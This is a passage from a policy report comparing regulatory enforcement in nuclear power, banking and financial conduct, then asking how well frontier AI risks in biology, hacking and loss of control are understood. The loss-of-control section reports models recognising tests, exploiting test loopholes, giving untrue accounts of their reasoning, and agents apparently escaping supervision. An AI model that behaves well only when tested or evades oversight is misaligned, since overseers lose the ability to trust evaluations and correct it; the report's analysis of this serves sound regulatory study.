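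Random inspections had a larger effect on workplace safety in California. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. One possible reason for the difference from Gujarat is that safety inspectors can point out hazards that an employer has overlooked and can fix cheaply. Cutting industrial pollution may need expensive equipment, which a plant will put off buying unless it expects a penalty.

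### When companies keep voluntary promises

All these regulators were enforcing existing duties, but a government deciding whether to create a duty also needs to know what happens without one. After the 1984 Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a code of good practice called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to the code, but in its early years they faced no explicit penalty for ignoring it.

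*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the pollution records of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, and found that members improved more slowly. It concluded that an industry struggles to regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires. Membership was therefore a poor guide to which companies were improving fastest. The slower progress does not prove that joining made companies worse, because they were not assigned to the programme at random.

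In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial sites between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own breaches of environmental law. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, which is a serious drawback because regulators would most like to reform those sites.

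The second finding fits the view that threats can crowd out goodwill. But companies that volunteer before anyone threatens them may have been more committed to begin with.

### What carries over to frontier AI

These effect sizes cannot be applied to frontier AI. The main study of paper mills used 84 months of data on 217 mills, or about 18,000 monthly records. The twelve AI companies with published safety policies would take more than 120 years to produce as many. A mill is also in breach when its pollution exceeds a numerical legal limit, and economists can estimate the damage from each ton. Nobody can yet measure so simply whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate.

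The effects found in other industries might carry over to AI companies if the reasons they occurred also apply there. Escalation works in air pollution partly because the EPA is lenient at first. Blundell and colleagues note that it "underdeters" one-time violations so that penalties can rise steeply for repeated ones. That makes sense if the first violation releases a tolerable amount of smoke. But if a first violation could let thieves take a dangerous model, the penalty for that violation has to be enough to deter it, and the air-pollution results are not a reason to start with a low one.

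These studies are more relevant to duties that a company can breach often with little harm to the public, such as meeting reporting deadlines or keeping test records. There may also be more near misses to count than the rarity of disasters suggests, if California's allegations against OpenAI are right. If companies had to report every loss of control over an agent, a regulator could treat a company that failed to fix the cause as a repeat offender. The count would be less reliable than a pollution reading, because a company that monitors its agents carefully will find more of these incidents than one that doesn't.

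The effect of one company's fine on the others seems the most likely to carry over to AI. Mill managers learned from their neighbours' fines because they were unsure how tough the regulator was. AI companies are now in much the same position, since nobody has yet paid a fine under the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. Because there are few of these companies and they have lawyers to study every decision, the first fine could teach them a lot. But it would have to be far larger than $48,000 to matter to them, and rivals might dismiss it if the case depended on facts peculiar to one company. The effect on the mills had faded by more than half in the second year, so a single fine would probably not be enough.

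A regulator with a dozen AI companies to oversee can visit all of them, but it still has to choose which models, tests and internal uses to examine. Its staff should be free to follow their suspicions, as long as those suspicions are reasonably informed. The regulator in the Gujarat experiment had poor information, but it knew roughly which plants polluted most. A new AI regulator might know less than that at first. Some random checks would then be worthwhile even if they rarely found a violation, because they would show the regulator what it was missing when it chose what to examine.

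Responsible Care is the closest parallel to the promises that AI companies made in Seoul, since in both cases an industry under public pressure adopted commitments with no penalty attached. One difference is that there are so few AI companies that outsiders can check whether each has published a policy, as METR has done, though checking whether a company follows its policy is much harder. If Short and Toffel's finding about surveillance also holds for AI, a government that wants to test voluntary commitments fairly should first make reporting and inspection compulsory. It could leave the safeguards themselves voluntary for a time, and would then have better evidence for deciding whether to make them binding.

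## Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgement: lessons from nuclear power, banking and financial conduct

Regulators can hesitate to act even when they have good evidence of a problem. A fixed trigger can force them to act, while case-by-case judgement lets them consider things nobody foresaw when writing the rules. American nuclear regulation relies mainly on fixed triggers and Australian financial regulation mainly on judgement, while American bank supervisors use both.

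### Colours and columns at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its Reactor Oversight Process since April 2000. Inspectors record findings at each plant, and every quarter owners report performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Each finding gets a colour for its importance to safety: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. Each indicator gets a colour based on the thresholds it has crossed.

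The colours determine a plant's place in the action matrix, a table that matches performance levels to responses. The simplified version below follows the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the current chapter of the agency's inspection manual.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the owner identified itself | Routine inspections |
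| 2 | Any other white results | Extra inspection of causes and remedies |
| 3 | One yellow result | Broader extra inspection, and a meeting between the NRC's regional head and senior managers |
| 4 | Two or more yellow results, or one red | In-depth inspection that includes safety culture, a letter recording the owner's commitments, and possible orders up to a shutdown |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public | Shutdown order |

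Staff place a plant in one of the first four columns by counting colours, but placing it in Column 5 requires a judgement, for example that the NRC has lost confidence in the owner's ability to run the plant as designed. Judgement also matters in Column 4, where the letter is compulsory but the NRC only has to consider stronger measures. The triggers therefore guarantee closer inspection and attention from more senior officials, but leave most decisions about sanctions to judgement.

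A plant stays in its column until it passes the extra inspection, even if the indicator that put it there has returned to green. A finding also continues to count while the owner appeals against its colour. In an early review of the process, GAO, Congress's audit office, found that more than three-quarters of the 103 operating plants had at some point received oversight beyond routine inspections, so the lower steps were in regular use.

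### Arkansas Nuclear One's route to Column 4 and back

In March 2013 a temporary hoist collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant, while moving a heavy part of a generator, killing one worker. The NRC decided in June 2014 that the owner, Entergy, had supervised the lift badly enough to justify a yellow finding for each reactor. The accident had also exposed faulty flood barriers, which led to a second yellow finding for each reactor in January 2015. Two yellow findings put a reactor in Column 4, so the NRC moved both there in March 2015.

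NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2016), the report on the in-depth inspection that followed, concluded that the plant was operating safely but that Entergy had been slow to correct some underlying problems. In June 2016 the NRC issued a letter listing 161 actions it would check. Inspectors returned eight times over the next two years, and in June 2018 the agency moved the reactors back to Column 1, according to NRC's *Briefing on Results of the Agency Action Review Meeting (AARM)* (2018).

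The matrix made the response predictable but not quick. The plant did not reach Column 4 until two years after the accident, because the NRC had to investigate each problem and settle its colour before that colour could count in the matrix. Any trigger that depends on an official assessment has to wait for the assessment to finish. The manual lets the agency take any action that safety requires in the meantime, so this kind of delay need not prevent an emergency order.

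### Green ratings at a corroding reactor

A more serious failure occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, all the plant's ratings were green in the first quarter of 2002, which led the NRC to believe it was the best performer in the Midwest. But acid had eaten into the reactor vessel's lid until less than half an inch of metal remained, a speaker told a U.S. Congress hearing.

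GAO concluded that the NRC should have found the corrosion, but that its oversight had not produced accurate information about the plant. Inspectors knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognise their importance. The NRC had also used its discretion to let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. Fixed triggers and judgement therefore both failed, largely because the NRC did not understand the plant's condition. A rule about what to do after a red finding has no effect if nobody makes the finding, and officials who misread the evidence will see no reason to override a green one.

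### Should small problems add up?

Until recently, three white results in one area of performance put a plant in Column 3. Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, proposed that white results no longer add up in this way. Gavrilas, then the NRC's senior staff official, argued that each white finding represents a low level of risk and should get a proportionate response. No plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated white results since 2015. But Gavrilas acknowledged that a plant with persistent problems might now stay in Column 2 for too long.

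Two of the five commissioners opposed the change. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* says the lack of such cases could mean that the old rule was working. *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* calls the decision premature because the NRC was about to change other parts of the process too. The Commission nevertheless approved the change in January 2026 (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*), and the manual followed in May. White findings that the owner identifies also stopped counting, to encourage owners to look for faults. Aviation regulators make similar allowances for reported errors.

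The absence of cases cannot settle the argument, because there would be none whether the rule was a good deterrent or unnecessary. Other evidence gives some support to Crowell. Pilgrim, a plant in Massachusetts, was already in Column 3 in 2015 when a safety valve failure led to one more white finding, which moved the plant to Column 4. The NRC then drew up a list of 156 actions for the owner to complete, so the problems went well beyond one valve. Under the new matrix, an extra white finding could not have moved the plant to Column 4.

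Gavrilas also cited an NRC review of plants where many findings shared a broad cause, such as human performance. These plants were at least twice as likely as others to move out of Column 1 within a year. This suggests that a pattern of small problems can be an early warning, which a system that considers each finding separately may miss. The review looked at shared causes rather than totals, so it does not prove that white findings should be counted cumulatively.

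A regulator can also loosen a trigger without changing its threshold. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the Commission voted in March 2026 for changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The agency says that plants have become safer since 2000 and that it can concentrate on the most important risks. NRC staff had also proposed new screening questions that would downgrade many green findings to "minor". Both changes may be justified, but they would probably reduce the number of recorded findings even if the plants stayed the same. Anyone who uses the colours to judge whether safety is improving would have to allow for that.

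### Why Congress tied bank supervisors' hands

The United States adopted fixed triggers for banks after a disaster in which regulators had too much freedom to wait. Savings and loan associations (thrifts) took deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than they earned on their loans, and became insolvent. Regulators lowered the minimum capital requirement from 5 per cent to 3 per cent and relaxed the accounting rules, which made weak thrifts look healthier. They hoped the problem would resolve with time, and the deposit insurance fund did not have enough money to close every failed thrift.

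Waiting made the losses larger. The owners of an insolvent thrift had nothing left to lose, so a risky investment could only help them, and insured depositors had no reason to withdraw their money. Political pressure also encouraged delay. In April 1987, five senators who had received donations from Charles Keating, who controlled Lincoln Savings, met its regulators to question their treatment of the thrift. Examiners in San Francisco soon recommended a takeover, but their head office took the case away from them, and the government did not seize Lincoln until 1989. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the total at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion.

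In 1991 Congress responded with "prompt corrective action", which requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls to set levels. Capital is roughly what would remain for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. The table gives two of the capital ratios now in use. One divides capital by assets weighted by risk, and the other, the leverage ratio, divides it by total assets.

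| Category | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Supervisor must impose at least one further measure, such as a forced share sale or new managers |
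| Critically undercapitalised | No separate test | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Normally a government takeover within 90 days |

These rules make it much harder to keep an insolvent bank open for years, but they depend on a capital ratio that is often slow to reflect losses. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $6 billion of capital, and its loans then lose $5 billion in value. If the bank has recognised only $0.9 billion of the loss in its accounts, its leverage ratio is 5.1/99.1, or 5.1 per cent, and it still counts as well capitalised. If it recognised the whole loss, the ratio would be 1/95, or about 1.1 per cent, which is low enough for regulators to take over the bank.

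GAO reported in 2011 that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis. Every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those at failed banks that had never gone through it. This comparison leaves out banks that recovered at no cost to the fund, some of which the process may have helped. Still, the similar losses suggest that the response came too late to make much difference to the cost of failure. Problems with management, earnings or loan quality usually appeared before capital fell.

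### What supervisors saw at Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors can also act on their own judgement before capital falls, through examinations, ratings and enforcement orders. They saw many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It relied on large uninsured deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

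The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and blamed the bank's managers first. But it also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they identified. Supervisors lowered their rating of the bank's management in August 2022 and began to draft an informal agreement that would require improvements. The agreement was still unfinished seven months later, when depositors withdrew over $40 billion in a day.

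The review attributed part of the delay to a change in supervisory culture. Rule changes in 2019 had exempted all but the largest banks from the strictest scrutiny, and supervisors had come under pressure to be less assertive and to gather more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, had some stake in this conclusion because, as the Californian broadcaster KQED reported, he had recently replaced the official who oversaw the 2019 changes. The agreement's slow progress is still a matter of record, whoever was to blame.

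Prompt corrective action would not have helped with Silicon Valley Bank. The bank counted as well capitalised until it failed, because the rules let it ignore about $15 billion of losses on bonds it intended to keep, when its total capital was about $16 billion. A trigger based on interest-rate risk might have worked better, as the bank had breached its own limits on that risk several times since 2017. But in 2022 its managers dealt with one breach by changing their model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller. A supervisor who relied on the bank's own figure would also have had to check the model.

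In March 2024 GAO suggested that Congress add triggers based on signs of trouble other than low capital. It also recommended that the Federal Reserve give supervisors clearer criteria for when to escalate. Noncapital triggers would have been tripped earlier at Silicon Valley Bank, but they would also produce more false alarms, since many banks with a few open supervisory findings never come close to failing.

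### Australia's "why not litigate?" test

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) polices the conduct of banks and financial advisers, and for years it was almost completely free to choose how to respond to misconduct. In 2018 a royal commission led by Kenneth Hayne heard that major institutions had charged customers, including some who had died, for financial advice they never received. In another case, ASIC settled out of court with a Commonwealth Bank subsidiary over misleading life insurance advertisements, and the company made a voluntary payment of A$300,000.

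Hayne found that ASIC tended to start by asking how to resolve a matter by agreement. He thought an enforcer should not start there, because it gave a company that had broken the law a say in the consequences. Long negotiations also delayed the outcome, and large banks could treat the resulting payments as a cost of doing business. In enforcement ladder terms, ASIC had serious penalties available, but companies had little reason to expect it to use them.

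The final report, published in February 2019, recommended that ASIC start by asking whether a court should decide the consequences of a breach. ASIC had already adopted a short version of this question, "why not litigate?", in October 2018. Once ASIC had enough evidence of a breach and thought a case would serve the public interest, its staff had to explain why it should not go to court. ASIC could still decide not to sue. Hayne accepted, for instance, that small fines without a court hearing could suit administrative failings such as late paperwork. He also wanted ASIC to separate enforcement staff from those who dealt with the companies day to day.

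The policy lasted less than three years. ASIC lost a prominent case against the bank Westpac in 2019 and the appeal in 2020. It had argued that the bank broke responsible lending law by assessing loans with a standard estimate of household spending instead of the expenses customers declared. Critics took the defeat as evidence that ASIC was too ready to sue, though a test case can clarify the law even if the regulator loses. In August 2021 the government issued new expectations that stressed economic recovery after the pandemic, and ASIC dropped the slogan under a new chair, who said it would use all its powers.

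ASIC continued to litigate after dropping its "why not litigate?" policy, and in September 2025 the bank ANZ agreed to penalties of A$240 million over several cases of misconduct. But in 2024 a Senate committee concluded that ASIC had "comprehensively failed" in its role and recommended splitting it up. The committee's criticism covered far more than the end of the policy, so it does not show that the policy would have worked had it survived. ASIC's reversal does show that a regulator can abandon its own enforcement policy as quickly as it adopted it. Prompt corrective action has lasted since 1991 partly because Congress wrote it into law.

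### What fixed triggers and judgement each get wrong

Fixed triggers are most useful when officials have reasons to wait that have little to do with the danger. The savings and loan regulators lacked money and faced political pressure, and even an honest official might have hoped that the institutions would recover. If a rule requires action at a set point, an official can tell a senator who objects that the rule leaves no choice. Companies also benefit because they can see what will bring closer scrutiny and what will end it.

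A trigger's weakness is that it covers only what its designers chose to measure. Supervisors could learn little from Silicon Valley Bank's capital about the risk of a run, and the ratings at Davis-Besse did not reflect the reactor's corrosion. The more that depends on a number, the more a company gains by improving the number without reducing the risk. Regulators can do this too. Relaxed accounting rules in the 1980s made thrifts look solvent and saved officials from having to close them.

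Supervisors who use judgement can take account of fast growth, evasive managers or an unfamiliar hazard. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors identified weaknesses that the capital rules did not capture, but they took too long to act on them. Officials have an incentive to wait, because they must answer at once for escalating wrongly but can usually defend a delay by saying that more evidence was on the way. They also have to work with the company afterwards. Without a deadline, each further request for information can seem reasonable even as the total delay becomes dangerous.

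These cases cannot establish which approach is better on average. Because inquiries investigate disasters, we know much more about when forbearance failed than about when it worked. Each of these regulators also used both approaches. The failures do suggest, however, that a regulator should not dismiss its inspectors' concerns because of a reassuring number, or allow inspectors to put off a decision indefinitely.

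### A trigger for a published decision

A hybrid of fixed triggers and case-by-case judgement would require a decision, rather than a particular sanction, when a stated condition is met. The regulator would have to decide by a deadline whether to escalate. It could still choose not to, but it would have to publish its reasons either way.

The NRC already does something similar when the response required by its action matrix seems wrong. The regional office writes a memorandum explaining what the matrix requires, what the office wants to do instead and why. The agency's most senior staff official must approve it and inform the commissioners, and the NRC then publishes the memorandum. Staff must also work out why the exception was necessary and whether the general rules should change. The exception can change the response but not the plant's column in the matrix, so the public can still see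 how the plant performed.

The NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* lists 23 exceptions between 2002 and 2015. Seventeen increased oversight, several as renewals of earlier exceptions, and six reduced it. At Salem and Hope Creek in New Jersey, the NRC increased oversight because of concerns about whether workers felt free to raise safety problems, which the colour ratings did not measure. At Monticello in Minnesota, a new security finding should have put the plant in Column 4, but the NRC chose Column 2 because the owner had just passed a major inspection and there was no sign of wider trouble. Some exceptions also led the NRC to improve its rules. After several plants needed extra attention while they recovered, it changed the manual so inspectors could provide that attention without a special memorandum.

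Prompt corrective action works similarly at its most severe level. A supervisor can keep a critically undercapitalised bank open past the 90-day deadline only if the deposit insurer agrees and the supervisor documents why another course would be better. When a failure causes a large loss to the insurance fund, an inspector general must publish a review of how supervisors handled the bank. Officials who delay therefore know that someone may later examine their reasons.

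ASIC's "Why not litigate?" policy only partly applied the same idea. It required staff to justify staying out of court but did not require ASIC to publish their answers, so outsiders could count the cases ASIC brought but could not tell whether it had good reasons for leaving others alone.

The default matters as much as publication. Under the NRC's old matrix, a third white finding in one area led to Column 3, and an official who wanted to be lenient had to ask for an exception. Gavrilas noted that the NRC can still deviate from the new matrix if several white findings justify closer oversight. But now an official who wants to be strict has to argue for the exception. If officials tend to avoid difficult decisions, that change will lead to less escalation even though the NRC has kept all its powers.

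Regulators who must explain their decisions can end up copying the same few sentences from one decision to the next. Requiring approval from someone outside the team that deals with the company makes this less likely, as does a later review of whether the reasons were sound. Publication can also cause harm. News that a supervisor is considering action against a bank could start a run, and the NRC withholds details of security findings in case they help an attacker. A regulator of frontier AI could publish the decision with a short explanation, and share any details that might help people misuse a model only with a legislative committee or an independent inspector.

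The hybrid suits frontier AI partly because an AI regulator's first triggers are likely to be crude, since it would have nothing like the NRC's 25 years of inspection records. If a poor trigger only forces a decision, the mistake wastes some staff time and may cause some embarrassment, whereas an automatic ban on a model could do real damage. For a danger that unfolds in days, the trigger could also automatically impose a short emergency order that would end on a fixed date unless the regulator published reasons to extend it.

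## How to judge whether a risk is understood

A trigger can force officials to decide by a certain date, but they may still not know enough to decide well, as happened at the Davis-Besse reactor. In February 2024 the UK government made understanding of risk an explicit condition for passing laws on AI. Its *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* predicted that every country would eventually need legislation "once understanding of risk has matured". Ministers argued that binding measures introduced too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or hold back innovation.

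The UK government also said it would consider legislation only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, existing legal powers could not do the job, it had found targeted measures that would work, and it doubted that all the companies would keep their voluntary commitments. None of these conditions defined a mature understanding of a risk. *What is in store for UK AI*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, called it unclear when understanding would reach the required level, although press reports in January 2024 had suggested that the government would publish tests for deciding this. The government itself listed when to intervene among the questions it had yet to work out.

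The policy also let companies slow down the research that legislation depended on. Ministers admitted that "we do not fully understand what the most powerful systems are capable of", and they gave the new AI Safety Institute the job of finding out. But the institute relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, so a company that wanted to avoid legislation could refuse.

### Questions that evidence can answer

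Judging whether a risk is understood requires narrower questions, because the general one is too vague to answer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) asks whether anyone can describe the chain of events that leads to harm, whether anyone can predict future risks, how quickly the risks are changing, and how far experts agree. It separately asks whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce the risk. The checklist below builds on these questions and adds others about testing, because much of the evidence on frontier AI comes from tests.

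| Question | What a good answer would look like |
|---|---|
| Is there a known route to harm? | A step-by-step account of how a model's abilities could lead to people getting hurt, with evidence for each step |
| Do tests measure it? | Tests of the hardest steps, on which current models do not already score close to the maximum |
| Do the results predict what happens outside the test? | Trials with real users, or records of incidents, that agree with the test scores |
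| Can anyone put bounds on likelihood and severity? | High and low estimates close enough together to guide a decision |
| Do safeguards demonstrably work? | Results from independent experts who tried hard to defeat them |
| Could evidence settle the experts' disagreements? | Experts on each side who can name a finding that would change their minds |

The cause of a danger can be well understood even when the danger itself is not being measured. Engineers know that acid corrodes steel, for example, but the colour ratings for the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did not measure the corrosion there.

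Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, distinguishes four kinds of incomplete knowledge. He uses "risk" only when people know both what could happen and how likely it is, as a car insurer does. Under "uncertainty", they can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for giving them probabilities. Under "ignorance", they cannot list all the outcomes. Under "ambiguity", they disagree about which outcomes matter or how to describe them, so more data may not help.

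People commonly call all of these risk, and so did the British government. If mature understanding means risk in Stirling's narrow sense, Britain's condition might never be met for a catastrophe that has not happened yet, because there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. A more reasonable standard is whether officials know enough for the particular measure they are considering. That knowledge can vary widely within frontier AI, as biology, hacking and loss of control show.

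### Biology: a trial with 153 beginners

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. The best models already outperformed human experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But a beginner with good advice from a model would still have to do the physical work.

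Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI advice helps novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with 39 four-hour sessions to complete them. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

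Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people in either group succeeded, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it (95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates: 0.24 to 2.62).

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success from AI, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. A 90 per cent chance would have required roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as they had.

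Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the group with AI, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the planned one proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight.

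The trial gives clearer evidence about these models' high test scores, which greatly overstated the practical benefit to these beginners in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem the "evaluation gap". Models often supplied wrong information for one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

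The trial offers little reassurance about today's models, because most of the models in it dated from the first half of 2025 and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Newer models may make fewer errors, and people have had more practice using them. A trained biologist might also catch mistakes that a beginner would miss. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In other respects, the work was easier than it would be for a real attacker, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

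The trial also cannot show how likely an attack is, because that depends on how many people would try and how many would be stopped, and no laboratory can measure either. Biological risk is therefore a case of uncertainty in Stirling's sense, because experts can describe the feared outcome but cannot give it a sound probability. More evidence would narrow the disagreement, but it comes slowly. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out six months later, by which time there were newer models. A government that waited for this kind of evidence on the latest model would always find that newer models had been released before the results came out.

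### Hacking: how big a jump was Mythos?

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a computer can verify whether an attack worked, for example by checking whether the model obtained a secret piece of text. There is also more experience to learn from. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, although it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

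When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was much better than earlier ones at both finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker needs both skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a clear jump in exploiting flaws but not in finding them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to exploit flaws, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Sceptics had argued that the two models were about equally good. Some had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others had relied on benchmarks on which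 both models scored close to the maximum, which made any difference hard to see. Newer and harder benchmarks revealed a large gap, so evidence settled the disagreement in about two months.

It is harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and they might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older one. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four mistaken reports. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Researchers could settle this by giving old and new models the same code to search and the same budget.

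Neither the benchmarks nor the counts of flaws measure how many more successful attacks there would be if everyone could use such a model. Epoch AI expects that defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by a policy institute, goes further and calls for urgent action on national security grounds. The two positions are closer than they sound, because IAPS bases its argument on the whole trend in AI hacking as well as on Mythos, and would still have a case if the jump in the ability to find flaws turned out to be small.

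Anthropic's main safeguard, limiting who could use the model, is more doubtful. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep attackers from getting strong hacking abilities. If so, restricting access gives defenders time to repair their software, but a rule that relied on it permanently would fail.

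### Loss of control: when a model recognises the test

Experts know least about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems were not capable of this. If California is right about how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face five months later, the early steps have already happened, but the steps from a temporary escape to a lasting loss of control are still hypothetical.

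The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model could then behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, said in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the AI news outlet Transformer, that several such concerns had been only theoretical until recently.

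Volkswagen installed software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and cut pollution only then. Regulators could blame engineers who had written the software for that purpose, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Regulators learn less from a safety test if dangerous models can recognise it and behave well. Suppose one model in ten would try to escape supervision if it had the chance, and a test catches 80 per cent of these models when they do not recognise it and never fails a safe model. If none of them recognise the test, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, down from 10 per cent before the test. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, the chance after a pass is about 6 per cent. If they recognise it nine times out of ten, the chance is about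 9 per cent, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a pass.

A model that tries to escape during a test has shown that it can behave that way, whether or not it recognised the test. Evaluation awareness therefore gives regulators more reason to distrust reassuring results than alarming ones.

Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that may not be true. An agent's behaviour can also drift as it interacts with its surroundings, so even a test done honestly before release may not describe how the agent behaves months later. The paper argues that regulation usually assumes people can foresee and control an activity's risks, and that autonomous AI weakens both assumptions.

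Loss of control is therefore the closest of these dangers to what Stirling calls ignorance. Experts cannot list all the ways it might happen, and the tests they mainly use to find out are becoming less reliable as models improve. Records of what agents do in ordinary work would help, because their usefulness does not depend on whether a model can recognize a test.

### How much evidence to demand

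The "evidence dilemma" that the Carnegie Endowment described is also a theme of the international safety reports. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, mentions two kinds of scheme that might ease the dilemma. One requires specific precautions when new evidence of a risk appears, and the other requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. When the evidence is poor, the developer can go ahead under the first but has to wait under the second.

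Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in a 2025 paper on the pitfalls of evidence-based AI policy that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect new or diffuse harms in favor of ones that are easy to count. They pointed out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They argued that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, for example by making companies document and report what they do.

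The historical comparison is limited because tobacco and fossil fuels are cases where the danger turned out to be real. A list of suspected dangers that came to nothing would support a different conclusion. But the argument about who controls the evidence does not depend on the tobacco and fossil fuel cases. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. If a government will not act without evidence, and companies hold most of it, the companies can delay action by not disclosing it.

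Rishi Bommasani and colleagues have defended evidence-based AI policy without arguing for waiting. They also want policy to speed up the production of evidence. Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which calls for an evidence-based approach but accepts that policymakers face a dilemma between acting on limited evidence and waiting for more. It adds that researchers still have only a limited set of techniques for finding out what a model can do.

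Both groups therefore support rules that make companies reveal more. They still disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts what companies do, and about who should bear the burden of proof until then. Better data will not fully settle this disagreement, which Stirling would call ambiguity, because it depends partly on whether people are more worried about a catastrophe or about losing the benefits of AI. A government that says it is waiting for the science may be postponing a choice that science alone cannot settle.

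### Matching the measure to what people know

Different measures need different knowledge, so a government does not have to understand a risk fully before it does anything at all.

| Measure | What officials need to know first |
|---|---|
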